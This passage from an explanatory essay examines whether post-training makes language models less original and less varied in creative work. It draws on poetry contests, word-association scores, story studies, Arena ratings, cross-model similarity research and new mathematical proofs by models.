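Repetition may also have affected the judgements directly. All five of Llama-Instruct's poems about sleep start with "Softly", and four of them start with "Softly darkness". All five of its coffee poems contain the phrase "Lifting fog". A worker who compared several pairs on one topic could easily have met these phrases more than once, and a poem that might have seemed fresh alone would then look unoriginal. (The paper credits some coffee poems to Llama-Instruct in one place and to Tulu-Full in another. The base model's poems have the same label in both, so the mix-up doesn't affect the originality result.)

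The winning poem about sleep suggests another problem with the contest, which measured originality relative to the other entries. The poem stood out from the other 14, several of which were almost identical. But it addresses sleep in old-fashioned verse, with "thy" and a heart-sick speaker alone in the dark, and would not have looked original in an anthology from two centuries ago. The contest also did not check for copying, so a base model that had reproduced lines from an old poem could still have won.

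The contest is therefore good evidence that a base model can write short poems that readers find more original than anything in a small sample from two aligned models. It is weaker evidence that post-training makes a typical poem less original. It also covers only one base model and 20 poems from each competitor.

### Unrelated words, but the same ones every time

Schapiro and colleagues separate the two qualities more clearly. They define point creativity as the ability to produce one answer that connects distant ideas, and distributional creativity as the ability to keep producing different answers. Their main comparison uses the Divergent Association Task, which requires listing ten nouns as different from each other as possible. The score is the average distance between the words' embeddings, multiplied by 100, and repetition between answers does not affect it.

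Each model in five matched pairs did the task 40 times. A model that never repeated a word would use 400 different ones.

| Matched pair | Score, base | Score, aligned | Different words, base | Different words, aligned | Aligned model's most repeated word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.0 | 84.0 | 341 | 13 | basket (40 of 40 answers) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.0 | 87.6 | 331 | 236 | fjord (19) |
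| Qwen2.5 7B | 79.4 | 76.1 | 298 | 120 | ocean (33) |
| Mistral 7B | 77.2 | 81.2 | 351 | 15 | apple (40) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 65.5 | 77.9 | 159 | 99 | silence (35) |
| Average | 77.4 | 81.4 | 296 | 97 | |

Variety fell in every pair, by about two thirds on average, while the average score rose. The aligned version of Llama 3.2 3B wrote nearly the same list each time, and that list scored higher than its base model's average answer. The rise in scores is less certain than the fall in variety. Qwen's score dropped, Gemma accounts for well over half of the total gain, and with only five pairs, a gain of 4 points could be chance. But the comparison does show that a model can lose much of its variety without its individual answers scoring lower on this measure.

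The same combination appears in much stronger models. GPT-5.4 had the highest score of the 55 aligned models that Schapiro and colleagues tested, and it included "quasar" in 39 of 40 answers. Even at a temperature of 2, "quasar" appeared in all 40. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ranked fifth, used "justice" every time. The researchers compare this with the psychologist Sarnoff Mednick's 1962 point that a person with a few strong, fixed associations can still be creative if those associations differ from everybody else's.

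A high score doesn't require repetition either. Command R+, an aligned model from the Canadian company Cohere, ranked 14th and used 351 different words at temperature 1, more than four of the five base models did. At higher temperatures, some of its variety came from mistakes, such as listing "grandiose" and "bewilder", which are not nouns.

The test may not measure creativity well. Schapiro and colleagues wrote a simple program that starts with a random noun and keeps adding whichever noun is furthest from those already chosen. It averaged 94.1, compared with 81.1 for the language models and 78.4 for people. A model could therefore score well by using a learned procedure or a memorised list of unrelated words. Among people, scores on the test correlate moderately with scores on another creativity test, which correlate only weakly with the achievements people report.

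Models that did better on the word test also tended to do better on three creative-writing benchmarks, even after the researchers controlled for general ability. Their scores showed no such link with the two benchmarks of variety across answers, so a model's score for one list of words is a poor guide to whether its next list will be different. The researchers had only about 25 models for those two benchmarks, too few to rule out a small correlation.

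### Better stories that resemble each other

Stories come closer to what people want from a creative writer. In the Olmo 3 study by Karouzos and colleagues, the finished Think and Instruct models' stories beat the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons, but their semantic diversity had fallen by 63%. By another estimate, 16 stories from the base model amounted to about 6.9 different ones, compared with about 2.6 for either finished model. A program that checks texts for contradictions still found more contradiction than agreement between a model's stories for the same prompt, so the events varied within a similar kind of story.

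A reader who wants one story is clearly better off with the finished models, if the judge is right. The judge was GPT-4.1-mini, and Karouzos and colleagues treat its verdicts as supplementary because language models have known weaknesses in judging fiction. Answers from the related GPT-4.1 were also part of the Instruct model's training data. This overlap can't fully explain the results, since the Think model learned from two other teachers in its SFT stage and won just as often. But the judge chose the better story, which may not have been the more original one. If its preferences resemble those of the crowd workers in the poetry contest, a conventional, well-made story would win easily.

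Human votes on recent models are available from the Arena creative-writing benchmark, which turns users' choices between two answers into Elo ratings, as in chess. If models A and B have ratings *R*<sub>A</sub> and *R*<sub>B</sub>, the expected share of votes for A is

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

The table combines these ratings with two other scores that Schapiro and colleagues list for the same models.

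| Model | Creative writing (user votes) | Unrelated words | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1423 | 84.5 | 75% |
| GPT-5 | 1376 | 89.7 | 87% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1429 | 91.7 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1448 | 89.7 | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1467 | 91.2 | 89% |

Developers have since replaced all five, but the ratings show that writing can get worse from one model to the next while benchmark scores rise. GPT-5 beat GPT-4o by 12 points on MMLU-Pro, yet the ratings imply that users would choose GPT-4o's writing over GPT-5's about 57% of the time. GPT-5.4 then recovered the loss in writing rating and kept the higher benchmark score. But GPT-5 is an exception to the strong positive correlation between writing ratings and benchmark scores.

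Arena votes measure preference, and in the poetry contest preference had no detectable relationship with originality. A high rating shows that people like a model's writing, but they might like it less after reading ten examples.

### OpenAI's explanation for GPT-5.2

OpenAI has said publicly that it let one model's writing slip while improving other skills. In January 2026, users were complaining that GPT-5.2's prose was unwieldy and harder to read than that of earlier models, particularly GPT-4.5. Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality* reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told developers at a meeting that the company had put coding and reasoning first. He attributed the weaker writing to limited resources and said it was not a lasting direction. Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman admits GPT-5.2’s writing quality was “screwed up” by OpenAI*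 (2026) adds that he hoped later GPT-5 models would write much better than GPT-4.5.

Limited staff and computing power would produce this trade-off even if a language model could be good at both code and prose. Altman gave no measurements, and other causes may have contributed. The later rating of GPT-5.4 fits the explanation, since an inherent conflict between the two skills would make it difficult for a model to improve on GPT-5's writing while matching its benchmark scores. But Schapiro and colleagues' ratings include neither GPT-5.2 nor GPT-4.5, so they can't show how far the writing fell or whether OpenAI kept its promise.

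Altman was talking about clear and fluent prose. A model could recover that completely and still begin every poem about sleep with the same word.

### The same answers from different models

A single model's most frequent answer could still be unusual, as "quasar" perhaps is, but that is much less likely if every model has the same one. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied similarity both within and between models, using open-ended questions that people had put to chatbots. They tested more than 70 models on 100 of these questions, collected 50 answers to each question from every model, and used embeddings to measure how similar the answers were.

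In 79% of the combinations of model and question reported in detail, the average similarity between the model's answers to the question was above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as close, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and Alibaba's Qwen-max, from competing companies, had an average similarity of 0.82. Some answers matched word for word. When the researchers asked for a motto for a page about success and wealth, two Qwen models replied "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

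The paper's best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues plotted 1,250 answers from 25 models and saw two groups, a large one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver.

How alarming these numbers are depends on how similar the same program rates two different ideas. Jiang and colleagues used answers to unrelated questions as a reference, which had similarities between 0.1 and 0.2, but they note that this only indicates the scale and is not a matched baseline. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) made a stricter comparison between answers to the same question that express different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8. Two descriptions of a phone case, for example, share a subject, a length and a tone even when their ideas differ.

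Some sameness remained after this correction. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas, so answering the same question might account for a third to a half of the high scores. Neither study asked people the same questions, so they can't show how much more alike the models are than human writers would be.

Schaeffer and colleagues also repeated the metaphor request with 15 newer models and had a language model label what each answer compared time to. Many answers contained several metaphors, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

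| Time is compared to | Share of 750 answers |
|---|---|
| A river | 80.5% |
| A sculptor | 18.4% |
| A pickpocket | 16.4% |
| A weaver | 13.6% |
| Fire | 6.0% |
| Currency | 4.1% |
| A train | 4.1% |

The researchers object to the description of two clusters because they found one dominant image, the river, and 36 others, which is worse for originality. When they counted only the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor, the river's share rose to 85.1%. In answers that Jiang and colleagues shared from 43 other models, it was 90.2%, and weaving had only 3.3%. The river is also a very old comparison. Someone who asks one of these models for a metaphor about time will most likely get the most predictable one available, so in this case originality falls along with variety.

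The answers about time were unusually uniform, though. By most measures they were among the least varied when compared with answers on 11 other topics that Schaeffer and colleagues chose in advance, including love, silence and food. The models' ordinary output also included less common images, and changing the prompt reliably brought out more variety. The models can produce other metaphors, but they seldom do unless the user asks for something different.

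Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NoveltyBench*, tested 20 leading models on prompts that invite many different answers, and found that the models' answers were significantly less varied than those of human writers. Larger models in a family were often less varied than smaller ones. This is better evidence of a shortfall than a similarity score with no human reference. The effect on a user depends on what the model replaces. Someone who repeatedly asks one friend for ideas will also hear the same favourites, but a magazine that replaces 20 contributors with one model loses the differences between them.

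Neither *Artificial Hivemind* nor *NoveltyBench* was designed to compare base models with their aligned versions, so the sameness they report could come partly from pretraining on similar text. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data and training on other models' output as possible causes, but they could not check because many developers keep their data secret.

They did find that reward models and judge models, which developers use for preference optimisation, matched human ratings least well on the answers that divided people most. They had collected 25 human judgements of each answer or pair of answers, and people often disagreed about which of two good answers was better. The base model's poems seem to have divided people in this way, with one first place and a poor median rank. A reward model that predicts a single shared taste would give such poems low scores, even if some readers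 loved them.

### New mathematics from post-trained models

Heavily post-trained models found new results in mathematics during 2026, which is evidence that post-training does not destroy originality in general. For example, GPT-5.4 Pro, a version of the model that kept answering "quasar", solved a problem posed by Paul Erdős about sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another.

A proof of an open problem is new in a way that a poem may not be, because specialists had looked for one and failed. The proof can still be a routine combination of known methods, so expert opinion matters in judging its originality. Jared Lichtman, a mathematician who had spent four years proving a related conjecture, said the solution belonged in "The Book", Erdős's name for an imaginary volume of perfect proofs.

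Such a success doesn't show that narrowing is harmless in mathematics. A problem counts as solved after one correct proof, however many attempts failed first, so we can infer little from the result about a typical attempt. An equally capable model that had kept more of its base model's variety might solve more problems. In the experiments on repeated attempts, some training recipes made a model stop finding solutions it used to find.

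Mathematics also differs from poetry in what training can reward. A program or a careful reader can confirm that a strange proof is correct, and the proof then loses no reward for being strange. Poems cannot be checked this way, so a strange poem is rewarded only if people or judge models prefer it to a pleasant one. The same post-training could therefore make a model more inventive in proofs and more conventional in verse.
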